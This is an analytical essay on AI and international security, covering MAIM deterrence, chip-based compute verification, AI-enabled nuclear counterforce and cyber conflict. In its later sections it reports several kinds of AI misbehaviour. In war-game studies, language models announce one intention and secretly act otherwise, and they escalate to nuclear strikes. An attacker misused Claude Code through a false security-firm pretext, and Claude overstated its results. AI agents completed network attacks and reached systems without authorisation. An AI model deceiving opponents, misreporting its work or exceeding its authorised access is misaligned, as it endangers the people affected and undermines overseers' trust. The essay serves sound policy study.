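Some critics would rather make such attacks pointless. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse and harden its own so that it doesn't have to rely on the promise. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, an approach inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.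 Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of that period backwards, because peace came from forces that could survive a first strike, while MAIM would require both sides to remain vulnerable to one.

Hendrycks and colleagues oppose hardening because it would let a state build superintelligence without interference. Which advice is better depends on how suddenly an AI lead could become decisive. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would let one state dominate. If so, resilience removes a reason for war and has little downside. If a lead could become decisive within months, resilient data centres would protect the leading state from interference while it secured its dominance.

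### Verification instead of spying

Inspections could reduce false alarms without lowering the detection rate. In the example of 20 projects, if access to the sites cut the false-alarm rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent while detection stayed at 90 per cent, about 83 per cent of alarms would be true, instead of 32 per cent.

Abecassis argues that using the threat of sabotage to win access for inspectors is circular, because a state cannot threaten to punish violations that it can detect only once the inspectors are in. It would have to threaten something else, such as harmless data centres. The approach is not completely circular, since ordinary espionage provides some information before inspectors arrive, but demanding access by threatening harmless targets looks more like blackmail than deterrence.

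Chips could do part of the checking themselves, so inspectors would not have to read a company's secrets. The simplest check is of a chip's location. Satellite positioning works badly inside a data centre, but a trusted server can send the chip a message and time the answer. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Delaying the answer can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. To make it seem nearer, someone would have to copy the secret key that identifies it into another machine closer to the server.

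Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed software for locating its chips, which customers could choose to install, and had demonstrated it privately. The software was a response to chip smuggling, which is an easier problem than arms control because the customer is usually not a government with its own chip engineers.

Inspectors who know where a chip is still need to find out what it is doing. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The chips' owner would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to see whether the fingerprints matched. They would need to check only a sample of the chips. If 5 per cent of the declared chips were taking part in a forbidden project, checking 60 at random would give inspectors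 about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Hardware-based guarantees would go further, because the chip would enforce the rule as well as record what happened. For example, it could be designed to work in a large cluster only with a valid licence. But the state under inspection owns the chips. Companies have tried for decades to build devices that protect films and games from the people who buy them, and skilled users have often broken the protection. A government that could open a chip and alter its circuits would be much more capable than those users.

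Hendrycks and Khoja called early work on verification promising in September 2025. But no great power is publicly known to have used such methods to check a rival's training runs, and Jeremie Harris still seems right that the United States could not confidently verify a Chinese halt. Random checks also cover only declared chips. To find hidden ones, inspectors would have to compare the number of chips factories produced with the number they could count in data centres, which is one reason Abecassis's early red line on chip manufacture is attractive. Any limit on chips would also have to tighten as algorithms improved. If researchers halve the compute needed for a given result every year, a limit that just prevents a dangerous project today would allow one a year from now that used only half the permitted chips.

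## Whether an AI lead could defeat nuclear retaliation

A state that loses the AI race may still have nuclear weapons, and the winner's power over it depends on whether the loser can use them. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib 2025), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that this question matters more than who builds AGI first. The winner will not rule the world if the loser can still retaliate. But if AGI can disarm the loser, the lead is dangerous whoever holds it, because threatened states would take great risks to save their deterrent, and if they failed, fear of retaliation would no longer keep the peace.

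North Korea shows how much protection a small nuclear arsenal gives. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that the country has a minuscule economy, 7 per cent of America's population and 2 per cent of China's. Before nuclear weapons, it would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it. Now nobody can safely invade it. Fearon compares the old kind of great-power conflict to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side usually wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

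Nuclear deterrence has limits, as the stability-instability paradox implies. Goldstein and Salib expect a state with AGI to win proxy wars far from its rivals' borders. If the United States lost the race to AGI, it might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still deter an invasion of its own territory.

To get more than that, the leader would need a counterforce strike, an attack that destroys the other side's nuclear weapons before they can be used. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* reviews how AI might make one technically feasible in the 2030s. The easiest version is a surprise attack in peacetime, when missile silos, bombers, mobile launchers in their garrisons and submarines in port are all at known locations. The attacker would need to find only a handful of submarines at sea, destroy everything else before the victim could launch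 it, and shoot down whatever survived. A state that feared such an attack could make it much harder by sending its submarines to sea and moving its mobile launchers out of their garrisons.

### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are slow and survive mostly by staying hidden. AI could help find them by combining faint clues from sonar, satellites and underwater drones that mean little separately. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) compares this with American car insurers, whose phone apps combine location and network data to work out whether a parent or a teenager is driving. He counts submarines among the moving targets that AI is making easier to track. According to Pimpale, the United States could already track almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s.

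The comparison with cars has an obvious weakness because submarines, unlike phones, try not to broadcast their position. Goldstein and Salib note that physics limits how much usable information, such as engine noise, gets through churning seawater. Better software can pick a weak signal out of background noise, but only if the signal reaches the sensor.

A nuclear submarine cannot hide the antineutrinos from its reactor, because these particles pass through almost anything. That includes detectors, which therefore have to be enormous. Hallsjö (2026), in *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos*, calculates that a 20,000-tonne detector in the Strait of Gibraltar would have about a 51 per cent chance of detecting a submarine on an unfavourable route, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.6 per cent. On his measure of how clearly the submarine stands out from the background, one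 detector scores 2.5 and a line of three scores 4.7. Across the much wider waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, about 80 detectors would score only 1.6.

Even a reliable line of sensors across a strait would only show that a submarine had passed. If the submarine then moved at 10 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction, it could be anywhere in about 2,800 square kilometres of sea after three hours, and in about 181,000 after a day. An attacker would therefore have to follow every submarine continuously or find them all again at the moment of attack.

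The defender can keep more submarines at sea and surround them with decoys. Fearon relays a more unusual suggestion that, if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, countries could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies cannot follow.

### Tracking mobile launchers

Some land-based missiles travel on trucks, which can leave their garrisons in a crisis and hide. AI offers a clearer advantage against them than at sea, because satellites can photograph roads and forests and software can search the images faster than people can. Pimpale thinks a large satellite network could locate most launchers even after they dispersed, although the defender could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. Goldstein and Salib describe a more ambitious proposal from Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which billions of tiny drones would disable the weapons once sensors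 had found them.

However, locating "most" launchers is not enough to prevent retaliation. Suppose an attacker has an independent chance p of finding and destroying each of 100 launchers. The chance of destroying them all is p¹⁰⁰, and the average number of survivors is 100 × (1 − p). The last column below shows how large a prize would justify the strike in Tan's nuclear example, where an attack costs 10 and retaliation costs 1,000. It assumes that a single surviving launcher is enough for full retaliation.

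| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average survivors | Prize needed to justify a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 5 | About 170,000 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 | About 1,760 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 | About 116 |

Raising the success rate against launchers from 95 to 99.9 per cent makes a hopeless attack tempting, but it requires cutting the failure rate to a fiftieth of what it was. The last few failures are likely to be the hardest to remove, because they come from the best-hidden launchers.

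It is also a poor assumption that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', since the same satellites, software and intelligence would guide the whole attack. If, in the 95 per cent case, everything depends on one surveillance network that works 95 per cent of the time and otherwise finds nothing, five launchers still survive on average. But the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying every launcher and a 5 per cent chance of destroying none, and a reckless leader might prefer that gamble to almost certain retaliation by a few missiles.

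A plan that looks excellent can also fail because one problem affects every strike at once. Suppose exercises suggest that an attacker has a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the defender has a new kind of decoy that cuts this rate to 50 per cent for every launcher. The chance of destroying all 100 falls from 90 to 81 per cent, and if the decoy exists, about 50 launchers survive. The attacker would probably not discover the decoy beforehand, because nobody can rehearse against the real target.

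Decoys increase the number of weapons an attack requires, even when they do not fool every sensor. If 900 convincing dummies accompany the 100 launchers, the attacker needs ten times as many weapons to get the same result. Commanders can also choose routes by tossing a coin, which Fearon notes no AI could predict. An attacker that could watch every launcher all the time would not need to predict their routes, so the defender would still have to interrupt the surveillance, for instance by moving launchers through a tunnel.

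### Shooting down what survives

Missile defence matters to this plan because it would only have to stop the missiles that survive a first strike. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. A full Russian attack would overwhelm them. But if only five missiles survived, with one warhead each, the United States could fire eight interceptors at each warhead. If misses were independent, it would have about a 99 per cent chance of stopping all five.

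Cheap decoys would undo this. If each of the five missiles also released nine decoys that sensors could not tell from the warhead, 44 interceptors would face 50 targets, and the chance of stopping every warhead would drop below 3 per cent. Pimpale proposes building far more interceptors, thousands on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit, once AI has made them cheap. So many are needed in orbit because they circle the Earth, and only a few would be close enough to intercept a missile when it took off.

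States can also evade missile defences. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (Wright and Fetter, 2026) examines weapons that enter orbit and then brake towards a target before completing a full circuit. China tested a similar system in 2021. Flying at about 120 kilometres, such a weapon would pass beneath current American interceptors, whose infrared sensors cannot work at that height because air friction heats them too much. But over 10,000 kilometres, a missile can carry only a third to a half as much warhead weight this way as it could on an ordinary trajectory. If the loss is two-thirds and every remaining warhead gets through, the method is worth using only when the defence would stop more than two-thirds of ordinary warheads.

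Russia has developed other ways around missile defences, including Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could take a long and indirect route to its target. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) notes that experts see no imminent collapse in Russia's ability to retaliate, even with more American missile defences. Fearon asks why a state facing a perfect shield would not smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities, as traffickers do with drugs. That might restore deterrence, but it would be a terrible way to keep the peace.

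### Attacking the order to retaliate

An attacker could try to stop anyone from ordering retaliation, rather than try to destroy most of the weapons. AI could help by finding flaws in command networks, tracking leaders, or making it cheaper to build weapons that arrive with little warning. This approach involves fewer targets than the others. Wright and Fetter estimate that as few as five warheads, or ten to allow for failures, could strike the White House, the Pentagon, two important air bases and an alternate command bunker.

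Time is the main constraint. On their timeline, an ordinary long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Satellites detect the launch within a minute, the president hears of it after four to nine minutes, and ground radar confirms the attack after about ten. A low-flying orbital weapon would arrive in about 20 minutes, and radar would not confirm it until minute 15. American doctrine allows silo-based missiles to be launched on warning only if both satellites and radar have detected an attack, so the time available to launch them before impact would shrink from 20 minutes to five.

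Wright and Fetter think the United States would still have time to respond in that case, so an attacker could not count on escaping retaliation. They worry more about weapons disguised as satellites, which would give only a few minutes' warning. Pimpale imagines an attacker disguising them as a data centre in space. Such weapons would violate the Outer Space Treaty, but Wright and Fetter say nobody has yet developed a technical way to check whether a satellite carries a nuclear warhead. They expect a government to try this only if it already believed nuclear war was likely.

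A cyberattack would give even less warning, but the equipment it would target is old and isolated. Goldstein and Salib write that American nuclear weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly. Fearon accepts that some orders must travel electronically, and suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. He also notes that a command system would be disabled only temporarily, so the attacker would have to follow up by bombing the country or overthrowing its government. He offers no defense against an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers in the system, although he suspects that such an AI would create bigger problems than those involving nuclear weapons.

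The risk of cyberattack could also discourage a first strike. A government planning one could never be sure that its rival had not broken into its systems, and Fearon thinks this uncertainty might make peace slightly more likely if both sides were equally exposed.

### Whether the defender has time

All these countermeasures take time to build. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) warns that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware by an order of magnitude. A state leading in AI could then quickly build the means for a counterforce strike, while states with weaker AI struggled to respond. Pimpale estimates that this would take two to five years once its lead was large enough.

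A tenfold fall in the cost of interceptors is a lot to expect from AI. If materials, factory work and testing make up 30 per cent of an interceptor's cost and AI does not make them cheaper, the total cannot fall below 30 per cent of its present level, even if design becomes free. Robots might make factory work cheaper, but that would require another advance. Pimpale accepts that experiments would eventually limit how much AI could speed up weapons research.

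The length of the lead matters just as much. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If China stayed only that far behind, it could match the attacker's initial AI within seven months and spend most of the two to five years using it to design countermeasures. But Pimpale expects leads to grow, because laboratories will guard their secrets better and the AI research feedback loop will favour the leader. The attacker would then revise its plans faster than the defender could adapt.

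Fearon thinks this underestimates how many things an attacker must get right. If a strike depended on 1,000 steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only about 37 per cent. A planner can add backups, but nobody can test the whole operation, so even a superintelligence might be unable to tell how likely it was to succeed. According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 found that the new MX missile might, under generous assumptions, destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Even with a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each silo, the chance of destroying all of them would have been about 25 per cent, without counting the Soviet missiles on submarines.

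A first strike is less likely to succeed against forces at sea and on alert than against forces in port and in garrison. Fearon's conclusion applies to states with "well-postured" nuclear forces, but Russia and China leave many of theirs exposed in peacetime. If they see the danger coming, they can correct this weakness much faster than an attacker can put 100,000 interceptors into orbit. Fearon concedes, though, that restoring a deterrent could be dangerous because it may involve an arms race.

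### Fear of a first strike

Leaders may act on a danger they wrongly believe is real, as Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage point out in the same collection as Fearon. Brundage warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. In the earlier example of Schelling's reciprocal fear, leaders who wrongly believed their missiles were vulnerable would have reason to strike first once they thought an attack was more than 60 per cent likely, instead of 95 per cent.

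Less drastic responses are dangerous too. Trinkunas and Lin think states might adopt launch-on-warning policies for newly vulnerable forces, which would make them more likely to react to a false alarm. Russia could launch Burevestnik missiles early in a crisis to keep them safe, but a rival might mistake this for an attack. Goldstein and Salib consider "dead hand" systems, which would launch automatically unless someone kept sending a signal to stop them. Such a system would make it pointless to kill the president or party leader, but even a 1 per cent annual risk of an accidental launch would add up to about 18 per cent over 20 years.

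Automation remains risky even when a person is in charge. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball warns that commanders short of time may trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement. He calls requiring a human to stay "in the loop" necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed what that requirement means or how to enforce it.

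Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in her chapter of the 2025 collection that faster AI progress could reduce these dangers. She thinks the most dangerous period is the long one before AGI arrives, when governments know little about each other's abilities and assume the worst. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quick transition would shorten this period. Advanced AI could then simulate crises to help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret a blockade or a troop movement.

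Kreps's argument assumes that governments can see enough of each other's progress to form accurate expectations, but a fast race gives them reasons to hide it. Speed also leaves less time to build tunnels and submarines. Her proposal would help most if both countries reached the same level together, and least if one moved ahead quickly. It also depends on how well AI systems can predict what a frightened opponent will do, which researchers have begun to test.

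### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

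At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No player chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing badly. The opponent backed down after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks that Payne could follow up. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times a simulated accident escalated a more limited move that GPT-5.2 had chosen.

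In the nine games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game it played against another model. In the 12 games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent of its matches. Its opponents had predicted its moves fairly well until then. In two games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 launched the attack that defeated it. This is a problem for Kreps's idea because leaders would most need an accurate forecast when a rival was running out of time and about to change its behaviour.

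The experiment shows much less about what governments would do. It included only 21 games, and Payne could not separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios. Some scenarios included a warning that the player's opportunity might not come again, which encouraged it to take risks. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reported that the paper had not been peer reviewed. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all the games were in English, and finds that some models recommend a nuclear strike much less often when they reason in Japanese.

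A larger test produced far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, varying which real country made the decision, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8 and 23 per cent of the time, and most of those choices were threats. No model chose actual use more than 1.9 per cent of the time.

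Part of the gap comes from the length of Payne's games. They averaged about 16 turns, so the two players together made about 32 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 46 per cent of games would include at least one use. The rest probably comes from the scenarios, the models and how each side reacted to the other's escalation.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a language model is more likely to advise a leader than to replace one. Jensen and colleagues asked models each question five times, changing only the order of the options. A model gave the same answer all five times on 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. A leader's staff could therefore get different advice by asking again with the options in a different order.

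## Whether cyber conflict stays limited as AI improves

Hackers already use language models to break into computer networks, while governments can keep the models away from nuclear weapons. If AI makes great-power rivalry more dangerous, the effect will therefore probably appear sooner in cyber operations than in nuclear forces. States have attacked one another's networks for decades without starting a war that way. Whether this lasts depends on why they have held back, because AI could remove some of the reasons but not others.

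### The record so far

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness built one of the main records of these attacks, the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset, which lists cyber operations between pairs of rival states. Its compilers code every incident by the same rules instead of collecting the most alarming ones. The second version, introduced in the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, has more than 400 incidents from 2000 to 2020. In *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data*, Valeriano and Maness (2018) criticize exaggerated claims, based on few observations, that had drowned out more measured research. Maness, Valeriano and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)*, conclude that people tend to exaggerate how much states use cyber operations.

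None of those incidents is known to have started a war. That is good evidence that the usual cyber operation is not very dangerous, but weaker evidence about rare disasters. If each incident had the same independent chance of causing a war, no wars in 400 incidents would still be compatible with a chance as high as 0.75 per cent. At that rate, another 100 incidents would have about a 53 per cent chance of causing at least one war. The true risk is probably much lower, but the count alone is not enough to establish that.

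The record also omits undisclosed operations and stops before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (2026) argues that researchers rarely measure escalation by transparent rules and often use the number or severity of incidents instead. A rising count could mean that states are escalating or that security companies are detecting more incidents.

States occasionally respond to hacking with military force. In May 2019, Israel struck a building in Gaza where it said Hamas's cyber operators worked. But the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes, so the hacking did not start the fighting.

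The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes a set of wargames followed by a survey of 800 people recruited online. Players acting as leaders in Beijing tended to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments. In the survey, about 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and only 18 per cent preferred an escalatory offensive option. The sampling error on that last figure is about three percentage points. The bigger uncertainty is whether members of the public, who lose nothing if they choose badly in a hypothetical crisis, behave like a president and his advisers would in a real one.

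*Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* reports that in survey experiments on military crises, people who had a wide range of possible responses more often than not used the cyber ones to calm the crisis. President Trump made a similar choice in June 2019. After Iran shot down an American drone, he called off air strikes, and American forces carried out a cyberattack on Iranian systems instead.

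In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans to respond to attacks that differed in method. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack with the same effects. Cyberattacks usually do less damage, but the method itself seems to act as a threshold. A presentation from the Hoover Institution (2020) argues that the United States needs such thresholds in its strategy, both to keep its own cyberattacks from escalating and to deter the most serious attacks by others.

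Cyber conflict may not stay limited when the target is a nuclear command system. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a wargame with 580 players in which some teams could hack the rival's nuclear command system, some learned that their own was vulnerable, and others faced both conditions or neither. Players who feared for their own system did not rush to use nuclear weapons. Players who were confident that they could hack the other side planned more aggressive counterforce campaigns, which suggests that a government's overconfidence in its own cyber weapons may be more dangerous than its fear of a rival's.

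### Why states have held back

Fear of retaliation is the explanation for limited cyber conflict that is closest to classical deterrence. It works best if states threaten to retaliate only against serious attacks. Erica Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, writes that great powers have struggled to deter malicious cyber activity in general but have done better at deterring specific attacks in particular contexts.

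Sulmeyer's point about limited effects supports another possible explanation, that cyberattacks have been too weak to be worth escalating. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that they usually destroy less than nuclear and most conventional attacks, so states have less to lose both when they suffer one and when they launch one. On this view, cyber conflict has stayed limited because states lacked a cyberweapon that could win anything important, not because they showed much restraint.

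Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan, in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, put more weight on espionage. An intruder who shuts down a network usually reveals its access and loses the intelligence it could have kept collecting. They also think secrecy helps by giving both sides time to cool down, since the victim is not publicly humiliated and the attacker can deny responsibility. They make an exception for cyber threats to nuclear command systems, where a state could escalate by mistake because the same digital networks support its conventional and nuclear forces.

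To illustrate the espionage explanation, suppose access to a rival's network yields intelligence worth 5 a month, and an intruder who gets caught needs a year to break in again. Using the access for an attack would expose the intruder and forfeit intelligence worth 60, so an attack that gains 30 is not worth making even without a threat of retaliation. This restraint depends on how long it takes to get back in.

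### Volt Typhoon, Salt Typhoon and the 2015 agreement

These explanations imply different behaviour by intruders once they are inside a network, and two Chinese campaigns help to distinguish between the explanations. Volt Typhoon looks the less like espionage of the two. American agencies warned in February 2024 that its hackers had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that the choice of targets did not fit ordinary intelligence gathering, and thought China was preparing to disrupt these services in a major crisis or war.

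The hackers most likely did not turn off the water because China feared retaliation or had nothing to gain from a blackout in peacetime. The value of espionage can't explain their restraint, since a small utility has few secrets worth protecting access to. China probably didn't expect the effects to be weak either, because it would then have had no reason to prepare such attacks for years. Fear of retaliation and the lack of any gain would both keep the access unused in peacetime, but the lack of gain would no longer be a reason for restraint once a war over Taiwan began.

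China denies responsibility for Volt Typhoon. However, the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Americans at a private meeting in Geneva had understood remarks by Chinese officials as an indirect admission and a warning about US support for Taiwan. If they were right, Beijing was using the intrusions as a deterrent. But a threat based on secret access gets weaker when the victim learns where to look. War on the Rocks argues more generally that demonstrating a cyber capability, unlike testing a missile, can prompt the other side to fix the flaw it depends on.

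Salt Typhoon fits the espionage explanation much better. Its hackers entered at least nine American telecommunications companies, collected call records, and reached systems the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. Shutting down the phone network would have cut off a very valuable source of intelligence. The United States responded with measures such as sanctions on a Chinese company it linked to the hackers. This was a mild response to a serious loss, but the United States also spies on foreign communications, so it would have trouble treating the practice as an act of war.

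The 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping is a test of whether governments can limit cyber operations by negotiation. They agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property for commercial gain, and set up ways to exchange information and help with investigations. According to Yang and Zhang, in *防止一场人工智能世界大战* ("Preventing an AI World War"), recorded attacks by groups in China then fell steeply, although analysts noted that the decline had begun well before the agreement. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that network break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years, starting in mid-2014.

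The decline began before the agreement, so the agreement can't have started it. Yang and Zhang mention internal changes in China's military and cyber agencies as a possible cause. Another is the US indictment of five Chinese military officers for hacking in May 2014, which fits the timing, although nobody expected them to stand trial. The hackers may instead have become better at hiding, but for concealment alone to produce a 90 per cent fall, the share of break-ins that companies detected would have had to drop tenfold, say from 60 per cent to 6 per cent. At least part of the decline was therefore probably real, and the agreement may have prolonged it.

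The agreement was also narrow. It covered theft for commercial advantage but not spying for national security, so Salt Typhoon would not have broken it. It did not forbid either side from preparing attacks on the other's power and water systems. The agreement is a precedent for limiting one kind of cyber operation that both governments could describe clearly, at a time when one of them may already have been cutting back.

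### What AI changes

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code programming tool against about 30 organisations. The hackers told the model it was working for a legitimate security company. By Anthropic's estimate, AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The group succeeded in only a few cases. Claude also overstated its results, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. Outsiders did not have the logs, so the figures and the attribution to China depend on Anthropic's account.

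Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, give a more controlled measure of ability. The institute built a simulated company network that an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and in May a newer version finished it in six of ten. The fact that both versions could finish the attack is more important than the gap between them, which could be due to chance with so few attempts. If both had a 45 per cent chance of success on each attempt, the newer one would still lead by three or more about 13 per cent of the time.

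If the gap is real, though, it could mean a much larger relative difference in longer attacks. If every step is equally difficult and one failure ends the attempt, a 30 per cent success rate over 32 steps implies a success rate of about 96.3 per cent on each step, and 60 per cent implies about 98.4. Over a 100-step attack, the same improvement would raise the chance of success from about 2 per cent to 20. Real networks also have staff who may notice an intruder and remove it, so neither figure is an estimate of how often these models would succeed against a power company.

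More capable AI would weaken the restraint that comes from espionage, because intruders who could easily replace a foothold would have less reason to protect it. In the earlier example, an intruder who attacked gained 30 but lost a year's intelligence, worth 60. If AI agents could regain access within two months, the loss would be only 10, and the attack would be worthwhile unless fear of retaliation prevented it.

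Where states hold back because cyber attacks have weak effects, that restraint is also at risk, since AI could let a small team attack many organisations at once. Lonergan notes that AI increases the speed and scale of attacks, but also of defence. More operations can raise the risk of war even if no single operation becomes more dangerous. Suppose each has a one in 2,000 chance of starting a war. At 20 operations a year, the annual risk is about 1 per cent, but at 200 it is almost 10 per cent. Governments might get used to the higher volume and react less to each intrusion, which would lower the risk again, but the risk would be highest while they were still adjusting.

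Fear of retaliation could survive these changes and even grow, because both countries have much to lose. Yang and Zhang argue that even the country with the best AI will remain open to cyberattack, and that this shared vulnerability gives both sides a strong reason to spare financial networks, communications and power grids. Both countries are vulnerable. BOL News reports that American researchers recently used AI to find a security weakness in WeChat, an app with more than 800 million users in China. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese AI models, though he has not published evidence of how much difference the models made.

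### Whether defence gains in the long run

AI that finds flaws in software is as useful to the people who repair the software as to those who attack it. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that growing investment by both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later. In their software example, while each side finds only a few flaws, the defender will have missed most of those the attacker finds, but once both sides find nearly all of them, the attacker has little left to exploit.

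A simple version of the argument starts with N flaws, of which each side independently finds a share p. The defender fixes a share f of those it finds. The number that the attacker knows about and can still use is then

N × p × (1 − f × p)

The table gives that number for a program with 100 flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable flaws if it fixes 60 per cent |
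|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 35 |
| 90% | 9 | 41 |
| 99% | 1 | 40 |

If repairs are complete, attackers do best when flaw-finding tools are moderately good, and near-perfect tools leave them almost nothing to exploit. If repairs are only partial, attackers still have flaws to exploit however good the tools become. The long-run case for defence therefore depends less on how well AI finds flaws than on how fast companies and utilities install repairs. A web browser can update itself overnight, but a water company may have to shut down a pump to update its control computer, and may run equipment whose maker no longer exists.

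Defenders have some advantages that the table leaves out. They can search a program for flaws before releasing it, when no attacker has a copy, and if both sides use similar AI, defenders will probably find many of the flaws that attackers would find. An AI laboratory can also give defenders a new model before anyone else, but that head start is short if rivals are only months behind.

Repairing software would not stop every intrusion either. Once inside, the Volt Typhoon hackers relied mostly on stolen passwords and the network's own administrative tools, which made them look like ordinary staff. AI might catch such hackers by noticing unusual activity on an employee's account, but attackers can use AI to imitate the employee more closely. It is hard to say which side gains, since each can train against the other.

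Improvements in cyber defence could make a crisis more dangerous while they are still under way. A state that has spent years getting into its rival's power grid will lose that access if the rival's AI finds and closes the way in. In peacetime, it would probably accept the loss and look for another way in. If war seemed likely, it would have a reason to attack before the repairs were finished, much as a state with vulnerable missiles has a reason to fire first. Defenders who find such access during a crisis might be wise to remove it from many networks at once, so that the intruder gets no warning.

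### Attacks that nobody ordered

In 2026, AI agents reached real computer systems without authorisation on several occasions. Such incidents make it harder to attribute attacks. Investigators already have to work out whose hackers were responsible, but with an AI agent they may correctly trace an attack to an American or Chinese company and still not know whether anyone intended it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how either government could assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

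Suppose a rival government ordered 90 of every 100 serious intrusions traced to its country. A victim that retaliates only when it is at least 80 per cent sure the government ordered an intrusion needs no evidence beyond the country of origin. If AI agents add 30 intrusions that nobody ordered, the government is behind only 90 of 130, or about 69 per cent. The victim now needs more evidence, such as a sign that the agent was looking for something only a government would want. Collecting that evidence takes time, which the victim may not have if its power grid is failing.

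Deliberate attackers can also claim that an attack was an accident, as Yang and Zhang point out. In the first worked example of deterrence, a threat to inflict a loss of 125 stopped an attack worth 100 only if the attacker thought retaliation more than 80 per cent likely. If the victim would believe a claim of accident one time in four, the chance of retaliation can't be higher than 75 per cent, and the threat fails. A victim could refuse to accept any excuse and hold governments responsible for every AI agent that operates from their territory. This would restore deterrence and give governments a reason to supervise their AI companies, but it would eventually mean punishing a country for a real accident.

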